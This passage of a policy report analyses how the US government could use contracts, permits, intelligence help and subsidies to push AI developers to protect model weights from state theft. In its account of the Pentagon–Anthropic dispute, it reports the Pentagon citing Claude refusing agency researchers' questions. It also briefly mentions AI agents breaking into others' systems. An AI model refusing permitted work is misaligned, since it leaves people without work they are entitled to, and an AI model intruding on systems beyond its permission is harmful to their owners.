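Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May that developers must pass a government review of their new models to be eligible for government contracts, according to CNA. The review would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computation to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and a new office in the Commerce Department would enforce them.

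The group wants the review to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons. A developer could pass with a harmless model or good safeguards and still keep the weights on poorly protected servers. Adding weight security to the review would be easy in theory, but the value of passing would still depend on how much a company sells to the government.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

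In a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its purchasing power for a purpose unrelated to weight theft. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 the defense secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

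The Pentagon argues that soldiers need software that works during an operation. In court, it cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the case, in which the government argued that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. An elected government also has a reasonable claim to decide which lawful operations its military carries out, without needing a supplier's permission.

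Anthropic argues that the Pentagon is punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, under a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company says the ruling against it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Pentagon could have ended the contract if it only wanted a different supplier, but the supply-risk designation also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon.

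The courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may do so (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon didn't need to show hostile intent and had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

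On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says contractors should treat the remaining designation as in force for now.

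The case also suggests that the Pentagon's influence extends well beyond its own spending. Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, compared with a $200 million contract, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that estimate, but a loss well above the contract's value is plausible, because defence contractors may have to stop using Claude for Pentagon work and some may find it simpler to drop it altogether.

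A security condition could use the same route. Suppose another 5% of the hypothetical developer's revenue comes from defence contractors that use its models for Pentagon work, and the Pentagon lets them use only models guarded to SL4. The developer would then have 8% of its revenue at stake, or $0.64 billion a year in profit. If all its rivals also upgrade, that covers the $0.4 billion gap as long as the chance of detection is at least 63%. The audit and adversarial test described earlier fall just short, at 58%. The developer would still have too little reason to upgrade if none of its rivals did.

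This calculation assumes that a developer that meets the condition keeps its defence sales. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance of losing them in any year over an unrelated dispute, the $0.64 billion is worth only $0.48 billion to it, and the necessary chance of detection rises to 83%. Excluding developers for other reasons therefore makes exclusion less effective for security. Developers may also hesitate to show Pentagon inspectors their defences if they think the department could use a finding against them in the next contract dispute.

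Under the Washington court's broad reading, the Pentagon might already be able to exclude a developer for poor weight security, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained the weights could study them for ways to manipulate the military's copy. Excluding a developer without warning would punish it, but other developers still wouldn't know what to fix. The Pentagon should publish the required security level, have someone outside the contract negotiations judge whether a developer meets it, and give developers time to correct failures before excluding them.

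## Faster permits, land and power in exchange for security

Developers need electricity and building sites, and governments control much of the access to both. A government could speed up a new data centre on condition that the developer builds it to withstand state-level attackers. In January 2025, a US executive order included such a trade in the terms for leasing federal land. A second order revoked the first six months later, and none of the terms announced for land deals since then appears to concern model weights.

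### Why speed is worth more than cheap power

The 1.8-gigawatt data centre planned at Paducah, Kentucky, would need as much electricity as about 1.35 million homes, by the rule of thumb in WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Power on that scale is hard to find, and IFP, the think tank that wants a national sprint towards SL5, calls the lack of round-the-clock generation the greatest bottleneck. By its figures, a new transmission line takes ten years on average. A gas plant can take as little as three, but the largest turbine maker was reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

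Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. IFP estimates that a data centre built around Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $11,250 per chip per year to build, spread over four years, and about $550 per chip per year to power. Halving the power price would save about $275 a year per chip, while leaving a finished data centre idle for six months would waste over $5,600 per chip. Cheaper power, which Thiergart suggested as a reward for security, is worth much less to a developer than getting power sooner.

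Permits also come early enough to influence a building's design, which capability tests do not.

### What has to be in the drawings

Some protections are cheap on paper and very expensive in a finished building:

| Feature | Why it is hard to add later |
|---|---|
| Shielding against radio signals, as in the SL5 draft | It must be continuous, and every door, pipe and cable has to pass through it |
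| Separate rooms for machines that hold weights | Power, cooling and network cables already run between the existing rooms |
| Few network routes out of the building | Other systems come to depend on the extra routes |
| Protective enclosures for chips and servers | They add weight and trap heat, so floors and cooling need spare capacity |
| Distance between the servers and the fence | The neighbouring land may no longer be for sale |
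| A secure area for inspecting deliveries | It has to be large enough for whole server racks and stand between the road and the machines |

The designer also has to leave room for equipment that doesn't exist yet. IFP (2025) told the government that chips can leak information through electromagnetic emissions, and that enclosures able to withstand attacks by a state without slowing the chips still need research. Existing classified data centres are only a partial model, because they didn't have to meet the same demands for performance and scale. IFP said no AI training data centre had reached SL4 at the time.

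Brookfield, the investment firm developing Paducah, expects construction and power to account for about 30% of the project's $100 billion cost. If security features added 5% to that part, the whole project would cost 1.5% more. Adding them later could require closing the site. If the invented developer's planned site would bring in $7.5 billion in annual revenue at a 40% margin, each month of closure would cost it $250 million in lost profit, on top of the cost of the building work.

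### Special compute zones and the January 2025 order

IFP proposes making this trade in "special compute zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in exchange the companies would have to invest in security against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP intends the government's help to offset the competitive disadvantage of paying for such security.

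Federal money has come with security conditions before. Companies that received smart-grid grants under a 2009 programme had to write cybersecurity plans. Chip manufacturers funded under the CHIPS Act had to show how they would protect their processes, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the money if they break the conditions.

President Biden had already tried something similar in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each to lease for frontier data centres. Applicants had to submit a security plan, including who and what could enter, and security was one of 16 criteria for choosing the winners.

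The leases would have required companies to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards. The standards had to protect property "including AI model weights" that a company developed, used or stored at the site or in the course of work there. Companies would also have had to report their investors and exclude any that the government considered a security risk.

The order left NIST and the AI Safety Institute to choose from existing standards instead of setting a security level itself. IFP considered the requirements too weak, but its own list has the same problem. IFP would start with several NIST standards, CMMC's third level, and the strictest federal baseline for cloud services, and it admits that these aren't a complete defence against the best attackers. RAND's SL3 framework and the SL5 draft didn't exist at the time, so an official writing a lease today has much better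 material to work from.

The lease also had nine terms besides security. One required enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour, and another required a plan to offer spare computing capacity to small firms. Each added term made the land worth less to a developer. IFP particularly disliked the clean-power rule because it thought gas would have to supply much of the electricity in the near term.

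### What the July 2025 order removed

President Trump revoked all of Order 14141 on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Order 14318, the *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Office of the President, 2025).

| | Order 14141 (January 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Winners of a competition for federal sites | Any data centre adding over 100 megawatts of demand, and several other kinds of project |
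| What they get | A lease and the chance to apply for federal permits | Faster reviews, possible loans or grants, and access to federal land |
| Protection of weights | Required by the lease | Not mentioned |
| Checks on investors | Required by the lease | Not mentioned |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment all qualify for help |

Only general wording about security survived. Financial support must be consistent with protecting national security, and leases on military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which seem to concern protecting the base rather than the model. A large data centre qualifies for faster reviews because of its size, regardless of how well its operator protects the weights.

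The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released the same day, calls for military and intelligence data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". For commercial sites, its security condition is that the equipment be free of technology from foreign adversaries. That would help against tampering in the supply chain, but not against a bribed employee or a hacker. The plan also recommends new technical standards for the military and intelligence sites, and an official could put the same standards into commercial leases.

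Congress hasn't filled the gap. The latest defence authorisation act's section on data centres at military installations concerns energy and usage requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The government may not need a new order or law to restore a security condition. Executive Order 14318 tells the Interior and Energy Departments to offer "appropriate authorizations" for federal sites, which leaves them room to negotiate terms.

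### The federal sites on offer

The Energy Department chose its first sites because they had room for both data centres and power plants, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie says the department invited proposals for four of the sites between September and October 2025, after the revocation. By the summer of 2026, the department was concentrating on Ohio and Kentucky.

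| Site | Companies and plans | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank and the utility AEP; 10 gigawatts | Announced in March |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield and NextEra; 1.8 gigawatts | Developer chosen in July, tenants still under discussion |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Lease under negotiation |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Department not accepting the proposals it had invited |

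Pounds reports the Oak Ridge decision in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The Paducah deal shows that the department can still attach conditions. The private partners in that deal must pay for the new power generation so that other customers don't, under what Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* calls the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The leases may contain unannounced security terms.

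Brookfield isn't an AI developer, so at Paducah it may have to settle the design of the walls and cable routes before it knows whose weights the building will hold. A security condition should therefore bind the builder from the start and pass to any tenant that brings in frontier weights.

The lease's security terms should also cover construction. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Vetting 600 staff is manageable, but thousands of builders will enter before the site holds any model weights, and one of them could leave a listening device inside a wall.

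### Delays that federal permits can't remove

A faster federal permit helps only if permitting is delaying the project. Federal environmental review applies when a project involves federal land, money or approval. A data centre on private land may therefore largely avoid it, and moving the project to federal land can add a review.

Datta, who helped write IFP's proposal, argues in *Compute in America* that the main barrier is permitting delay caused by the risk of lawsuits, rather than power supply. His example is the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which took about a decade to approve. This is a strong case for reforming permits for power lines, but a weaker one for data centres that generate their own electricity, because they may be waiting for turbines instead.

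States and utilities control much of the rest. Texas paused its grid queue in August 2026, and a federal permit couldn't have moved a project through it. Even at Paducah, where the federal government owns the land, state regulators must approve the power agreement. A state could reward secure data centres with a place in its grid queue, but it would need federal help to judge whether a site could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

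The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain them. If these limits keep tightening, help with them will be worth more to developers.

### Neighbours and the environment

People near these sites have reasonable objections. Paducah's power plant would be the largest gas-fired one in Kentucky. If the 2-gigawatt plant ran continuously and emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would release about 7 million tonnes a year. The site also has a large plume of contaminated groundwater, and the department expects the clean-up to last until 2065. A new local group, Protect McCracken County, has raised questions about the projects.

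Officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). IFP suggests going further by using national-security powers to classify some environmental reviews, which would make them harder to challenge in court, and possibly to override local zoning. It acknowledges that projects under the Defense Production Act, the main law it relies on, have so far had to undergo environmental review.

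Using secrecy in this way would probably be a mistake. The positions of guards and cables should stay secret, but neighbours need to know what goes into their air and water. If officials hide that too, people will suspect that security is an excuse, and lawsuits could use up the time the developer was meant to save. Skipping reviews on security grounds is also hard to justify when the site has no duty to protect its weights.

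### A secure site with copies elsewhere

IFP points out that developers can train models wherever there is power, but will probably put the data centres that serve users closer to their customers. A model trained behind shielded walls in Kentucky could therefore end up in ordinary buildings near several large cities.

Suppose the hypothetical developer keeps the same weights at two sites, each responsible for half of its 10% yearly risk. Upgrading one site to SL4 would lower that site's share from 5% to 2%, and the total risk to 7%. That reduction would be worth $3 billion a year to society, half the benefit of upgrading both sites. If attackers switched to the weaker site, the benefit could fall to almost nothing.

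The revoked order came close to solving this problem. Its lease term covered weights developed at the site, and a lawyer could have argued that the term still applied if they were moved to other buildings. A new lease should make this explicit, and it could allow weaker protection for models below the capability threshold.

### What six months is worth to the invented developer

If the site earning $7.5 billion a year opens six months early, the developer gains $1.5 billion in margin once. Spread over three years, that is $0.5 billion a year. The incentive gap for securing every copy is $0.9 billion a year if the developer upgrades alone, or $0.4 billion if all its rivals upgrade too. Since each month is worth $0.25 billion, the time saving needed to cover three years is:

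months saved = (incentive gap × 3) ÷ ($0.25 billion × chance that non-compliance is detected)

| Chance of detection | If rivals do not upgrade | If all rivals upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 90% | 12.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 58% | 18.6 months | 8.3 months |

Six months is enough only if all rivals upgrade and the chance of detection is at least 80%. Inspectors might reach 80% for the building, because they can check the shielding before the builders cover it. They would find it harder to detect a company that later relaxes its access rules.

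The $1.5 billion may also be too high, because the early months may not be entirely extra income. Chips age quickly, and a developer that opens later might install better ones. Security work could also delay the opening, and a two-month delay would reduce the gain to $1 billion.

Once the site is open, the developer has its reward but must keep paying for SL4. Taking back the lease would cost the developer $3 billion a year in margin, but few officials would close a $100 billion data centre over a failed inspection. Releasing land and power in stages, each after an inspection, would be more credible. The department's 2025 solicitations already invited phased projects, according to Perkins Coie.

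Order 14318 creates a more basic difficulty, because developers will compare the secure option with the faster permits they can get without meeting any security condition. If the ordinary fast track already saves five of the six months, the secure option saves only one more, worth $0.25 billion once, or about $0.08 billion a year. To make the incentive stronger, officials would have to withdraw a benefit that developers already have or find a new one to offer.

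The best rewards to offer for security are those the government can't give to everyone, such as priority delivery of turbines and transformers. A quick environmental review is less suitable because every developer can have one. IFP notes that the president can order suppliers to fill defence-related contracts ahead of others. Reserving that priority for sites that meet SL4 would keep it valuable, though utilities and other buyers would then wait longer for equipment.

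## Direct government help with security

Faster permits and early power save a developer money that it can spend on guards, walls and better chips, but money can't buy some of the protection it needs against a state-level attacker. A company can't purchase an intercepted message that reveals a planned break-in, or get a court order to tap an employee's phone. Developers have asked for this kind of help, and CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* quotes their calls for the president to confront "industrial espionage". In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*.

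### Sharing secret intelligence

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service can break into a common type of network switch. A developer needs to know which switch to replace, but not how the NSA found out. The agency can remove the details that would expose its source and send an unclassified warning. If the warning makes no sense without those details, the agency has to brief a few of the developer's employees who have security clearances, and they can't tell the company's engineers why the switch needs replacing.

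The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends using both channels. It cites two models: classified briefings for operators of critical infrastructure, and an Energy Department programme in which electricity companies send data about their network traffic to analysts, who compare it with government intelligence. A developer in a similar scheme would have to let the government monitor the edge of its network, and some of its customers might object.

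Agencies can send ordinary warnings under their existing powers. For classified briefings, the company itself normally needs a clearance, as do the staff who attend. To get the clearance, the company has to find an agency to sponsor it and accept a review of its foreign ownership, which could force a developer with large foreign investors to limit those investors' influence. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they pass threat data to the government, but it is temporary, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025.

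### Investigating suspected spies

A developer can check its logs and search its offices, but it can't see who else is paying its employees. The FBI can obtain bank records and, with a judge's approval, listen to phone calls. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in their conference room, but they needed the FBI to arrest the suspect.

A company that calls in the FBI gives up some control over how the case is handled. Investigators may want a suspect to stay at work until they learn who recruited him, while the company wants him out that day. A sensible agreement with the FBI would let the company cut off his access to the weights immediately under a pretext, such as a change of project. A trial may also expose the company's security failures, although judges can keep trade secrets out of the public record.

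The FBI already helps quantum-computing researchers before anything goes wrong. It leads a team with members from the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, which finds an organisation's weak points and writes a plan to protect against its particular risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *FBI-Led Team Protects Quantum Research From Spies, Hackers*. An equivalent team for AI developers looks like one of the cheapest improvements available, and the FBI probably wouldn't need a new law to form one. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith argues more generally that counter-intelligence needs to update its view of where the targets are, because much of the technology that spies want has moved from government laboratories to private companies.

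The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November 2026, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. One of its aims is to stop foreign states from misusing AI. But National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists functions that mostly involve coordinating investigations and lawsuits, some of which may target companies. A developer that fears prosecution may hesitate to let the FBI inspect its systems. An FBI protection team for AI should therefore have its own staff and a written limit on what it shares with prosecutors.

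### Attacks by the government's own hackers

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes the most ambitious form of testing. It calls for the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. They would sometimes start with an employee's credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

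Breaking into a company's computers is normally a crime, so the simplest legal basis for government testers to do it is the company's written consent. A developer can't consent for others, so if it rents servers, the cloud company has to agree too, and the testers need rules for any customer data they come across. American law bars the CIA from police and internal-security work, so its officers might have to advise the testers instead of breaking in themselves.

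If the testers tell the developer about a secret flaw they used, the developer can fix it, but the agency may lose a tool it uses against foreign targets. The testers could instead report which barriers failed after they got past the first one. The developer can strengthen those barriers without knowing about the original flaw.

Imitating a state's routine operation costs up to $10 million, so testing five developers every quarter would cost up to $200 million a year. Even then, it would take almost 15 years for any one developer to withstand 59 attacks in a row, the number calculated earlier as strong evidence of security. The tests are worth paying for because they reveal weaknesses, but they can't certify that a developer is safe.

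### Vetting staff without excluding foreigners

A company vetting a job candidate can call references but can't search intelligence files. State law makes private checks harder. In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person the nature and scope of the investigation and let them request a copy of the report. One witness told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they wouldn't want a candidate to read a counter-intelligence assessment.

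Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but an employee could lose a job because of a mistake in a file that neither they nor their employer can see. The government should let the employee appeal to an official who can read the file.

Requiring full security clearances would exclude many of the people who build the models, because the government grants clearances only to citizens, with rare exceptions. In 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures cited by Just Security. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so fewer than 70% would be ineligible.

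The number of people who need a clearance matters more. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 researchers, the developer would have to move 20 foreign nationals to other work if access to the weights required a clearance. It could lose all 400 of its foreign researchers if everyone who knows its methods needed one.

Nuclear power offers a better precedent, which Nevo also cites. Workers need a background check, including an FBI criminal-record check, before they can move around a plant unescorted, and non-citizens can pass it. Congress required the record checks by law, and it would probably have to do the same for AI. The Just Security proposal would match the depth of vetting to the damage a person could do. Most employees would need only immigration-status and watch-list checks. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign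 travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could copy raw weights would face something close to a clearance investigation. That seems right to me, because it puts the heaviest burden on a small group and doesn't treat nationality as proof of disloyalty.

### What the government offers so far

Congress has given the main task to the NSA. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires its director to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. The guidance must cover weaknesses particular to AI, the parts of the development process that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and the NSA may lend computing power for the work. The law sets no deadline, and the NSA can issue the guidance in classified form to whichever companies it chooses, so outsiders may never see it. According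 to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the previous year's defence act gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law, so a president probably couldn't abolish it by executive order.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 is broader. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include research that companies can't do alone, better protection for data centres, and all the kinds of help described above except criminal investigation. Another section calls for a plan to build high-security computing sites for the government's own AI.

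The 120 days ended on 3 October. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce partnerships, Congress still has to provide the money, and a company that asks for help and gets none can't sue. The policy also may not last. Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* describes President Biden's October 2024 order that agencies give AI companies counter-intelligence information. Trump's memorandum rescinded that order.

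Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed the executive order on reviewing new models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the NSA's director uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* says developers should plan for up to 30 days of government access before wider release. The main benefit for weight security is that the NSA will learn which models foreign intelligence services are most likely to want.

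CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under its earlier name. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't involve inspecting how the company guards its weights.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has no workstream named for espionage, although its chair, Jay Clayton, has warned about it. At its first meeting, the Force set up work on a risk study, incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Its recommendations are due by about 1 February 2027. Clayton's top priority is how companies report incidents, mainly those in which AI agents break into other people's systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Officials who want better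 information about theft could ask the Force to include stolen weights among the incidents companies report.

### The sprint to SL5

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two- to three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. The work would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as the quarterly attacks. Pentagon-funded researchers would find ways to rewrite insecure programs automatically. Agencies would share anti-tampering technology that the government has so far kept to itself, and the Commerce Department would trace where AI chips and software come from.

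Nevo wants the tools ready before anyone needs them. Developers wouldn't have to use them yet, so the effort wouldn't slow research. But tools alone don't give developers a reason to use them. A company that won't spend $1.5 billion a year on SL4 won't volunteer for something stricter, so the government would still have to require or reward SL5 later, which Nevo leaves open.

The effort would also produce small pilot data centres for running models securely. They could serve government customers and host a model whose developer discovers after training that it is unusually dangerous. This would help with the lead-time problem that OpenAI faced with Astra.

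A full-scale secure data centre would follow, owned by the government and run in partnership with companies. It would cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose construction cost $30 billion, spread over ten years, and the centre cut an SL4 developer's yearly risk of theft from 4% to 1%. If a theft would cost society $100 billion, the lower risk would be worth $3 billion a year for each developer using the site. The benefit from one developer would only just cover the construction cost, so the site makes sense if at least two use it and running costs are moderate.

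### Treating the best models as state secrets

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues for compulsory protection based on a model's risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information and keep the weights secret under state supervision. For high-risk models, staff would need security clearances, the government would audit the data centres, and the models and the methods for building them would become state secrets.

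Arnold doubts that any company can defend itself against a state without help, and he compares leading developers to private nuclear facilities. He thinks disclosure rules can't stop spies, and that catching spies after they have copied the weights is too late. His proposal is more interesting because he has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does.

His scheme would need a new law, because the US government can normally classify only information it owns, produces or controls. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the law treats as secret no matter who comes up with it. A similar law for AI would invite free-speech challenges, especially over methods that university researchers could discover independently.

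It would also be hard to decide when secrecy should begin. Arnold's criteria include strategic planning and whether a model keeps its goals under pressure, which are harder to measure than hacking. If a model reaches the top tier only after training, hundreds of people without clearances will already know how the company built it. RAND warns that overly strict security rules can create barriers for small companies and hurt American competitiveness, and losing the 400 researchers in the example above would do more damage than most rules would. I would keep Arnold's audits and strict vetting for the people and machines that can reach the weights, but not require secrecy for methods.

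In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) also want the federal government to treat the security of AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who can act faster than Congress can legislate. But the next president can reverse those actions, and lasting programmes need money from Congress.

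### Who pays, and who benefits

IFP (2025) calls the industry's underinvestment in security a market failure, which is the usual argument for public funding. If the government pays $0.3 billion of the yearly cost of SL4, the hypothetical developer's incentive gap falls from $0.9 billion to $0.6 billion, so it still won't upgrade on its own. Giving five such developers the same subsidy would cost the government $1.5 billion a year.

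Help in kind changes the calculation differently. Suppose threat intelligence and vetting lower the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 8% at SL3, and from 4% to 3% at SL4:

| Government help | Gap if rivals do not upgrade | Gap if all rivals upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $0.3 billion a year towards the upgrade | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Intelligence and vetting for every developer | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
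| Intelligence and vetting only for developers that upgrade | $0.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Both the money and the help, only for developers that upgrade | $0.5 billion | Nothing |

Free help for everyone slightly weakens the incentive to upgrade, because it makes staying at SL3 safer. The government should still give some help, since cutting the annual risk of theft from 10% to 8% saves society $2 billion a year. It should warn any developer that it knows is under attack by a foreign intelligence service. It can reserve money, continuous vetting and test attacks for companies that commit to SL4.

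A badly designed subsidy would also reward developers for neglecting security. If only companies that haven't upgraded qualify, a developer that has already upgraded pays the full $1.5 billion a year, while one that waited pays $1.2 billion. Developers that expect such a subsidy have a reason to delay upgrading, and a two-year delay by one developer would cause $12 billion in expected harm to society. The government can avoid this by paying the same amount to every developer that passes an SL4 inspection, regardless of when it upgraded. It shouldn't pay for SL3, which a company can reach without help.

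### New openings for spies and politicians

Every official with access to the weights is another person a foreign service might recruit. If 50 officials had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being recruited in a given year, the chance that at least one was recruited would be about 5%. That is higher than the total 4% risk of theft that remains at SL4. Officials can brief staff, vet them and test defences without holding a copy of the weights, and agreements with developers should specify that they will not hold one.

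The government's files would be targets too. In 2015, American officials discovered that hackers they linked to China had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. A central file on the debts and foreign relatives of every researcher with access to weights would help foreign spies choose whom to recruit. Reports from test attacks would also be useful to attackers, so they should stay at the company, where cleared officials can read them.

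Political control is harder to guard against, because the help itself gives officials power over a company. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that clearance decisions belong largely to the executive branch, so a developer whose staff need clearances would have little recourse if an unfriendly administration delayed the process. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the state to take more control of frontier AI and worries that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He doesn't deny the security risks, but wants solutions that distribute some of the power. Secrecy, like that around the administration's framework for reviewing new models, makes abuse harder to detect.

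The June memorandum already ties security help to compliance with its policies in one respect. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate those policies, which include a ban on suppliers being able to disable AI systems the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. If a developer in Anthropic's position received threat warnings under a contract, those warnings could depend on an exception that the Pentagon was free to refuse. EPIC criticises the memorandum on civil-liberties grounds in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

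A foreign intelligence service that steals a developer's weights can harm the public whether or not the developer has good relations with the Pentagon. The agency that sends warnings and vets staff should therefore have no role in contract disputes. Congress could also require a yearly report on which developers asked for help, how long they waited and what they received, so that an administration couldn't quietly leave a company it dislikes unprotected.

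## Combining the levers, and their effects beyond security

Upgrading to SL4 would cost the hypothetical developer $0.9 billion a year more than the developer itself would gain. A Pentagon contract, a faster permit and an export licence are each worth less than this incentive gap, so the developer turns down SL4 if the government offers only one of them. But officials can offer all three together and withdraw them if the developer fails an inspection.

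### Adding up the worked example

The Pentagon contract is worth $0.24 billion a year in profit, the permit $0.5 billion and the export licence $0.5 billion. The developer discounts the total by the chance of getting caught, so:

detection needed = incentive gap ÷ combined yearly value of the levers

| Levers in force | Incentive gap | Combined value | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | $0.9 billion | $0.24 billion to $0.5 billion | Over 100%, so it fails |
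| All three | $0.9 billion | $1.24 billion | 73% |
| All three, plus a legal duty on every rival | $0.4 billion | $1.30 billion | 31% |
| The same, plus $0.3 billion a year of public money | $0.1 billion | $1.30 billion | 8% |

The legal duty helps mainly by binding rivals, since its expected fine adds only $0.06 billion.

Together, the document audit and adversarial test described earlier detect 58% of violations. That is too low for the three rewards alone but more than enough once the duty applies to everyone. The document audit by itself detects 30%, just short of the 31% required with the duty in place.

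A smaller package of the duty, the public money and the Pentagon contract also works. It requires 33% detection and does not rely on export law or permits. An official who doubts that Commerce has the necessary legal power could start with this package.

These sums assume that the developer loses everything if it fails one inspection. That would happen only if the Pentagon, Commerce and the Energy Department shared their findings and acted on them. The sums also assume that the developer can't replace lost sales. If chips are scarce, it could sell other customers the capacity it had reserved for the Pentagon, and losing the contract would cost it less than $0.24 billion.

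None of this pressure exists yet, because no contract, lease or licence is known to depend on SL4.

### When the full set fails

Suppose SL4 costs $3 billion a year instead of $1.5 billion, while the business lost to rivals stays at $0.5 billion. With the duty and the public money in place, the gap is $1.6 billion. Even if inspectors catch every violation, the levers are worth only $1.3 billion, so the developer refuses. If the lost business doubles too, the gap is $1.1 billion and inspectors must catch 85% of violations for the levers to work, still well above 58%.

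The upgrade would still be worthwhile for society, which gains $6 billion a year from it, but the government would have to pay a much larger share of the cost. If lost business is $0.5 billion and detection is 58%, the government would need to contribute about $1.15 billion a year per developer.
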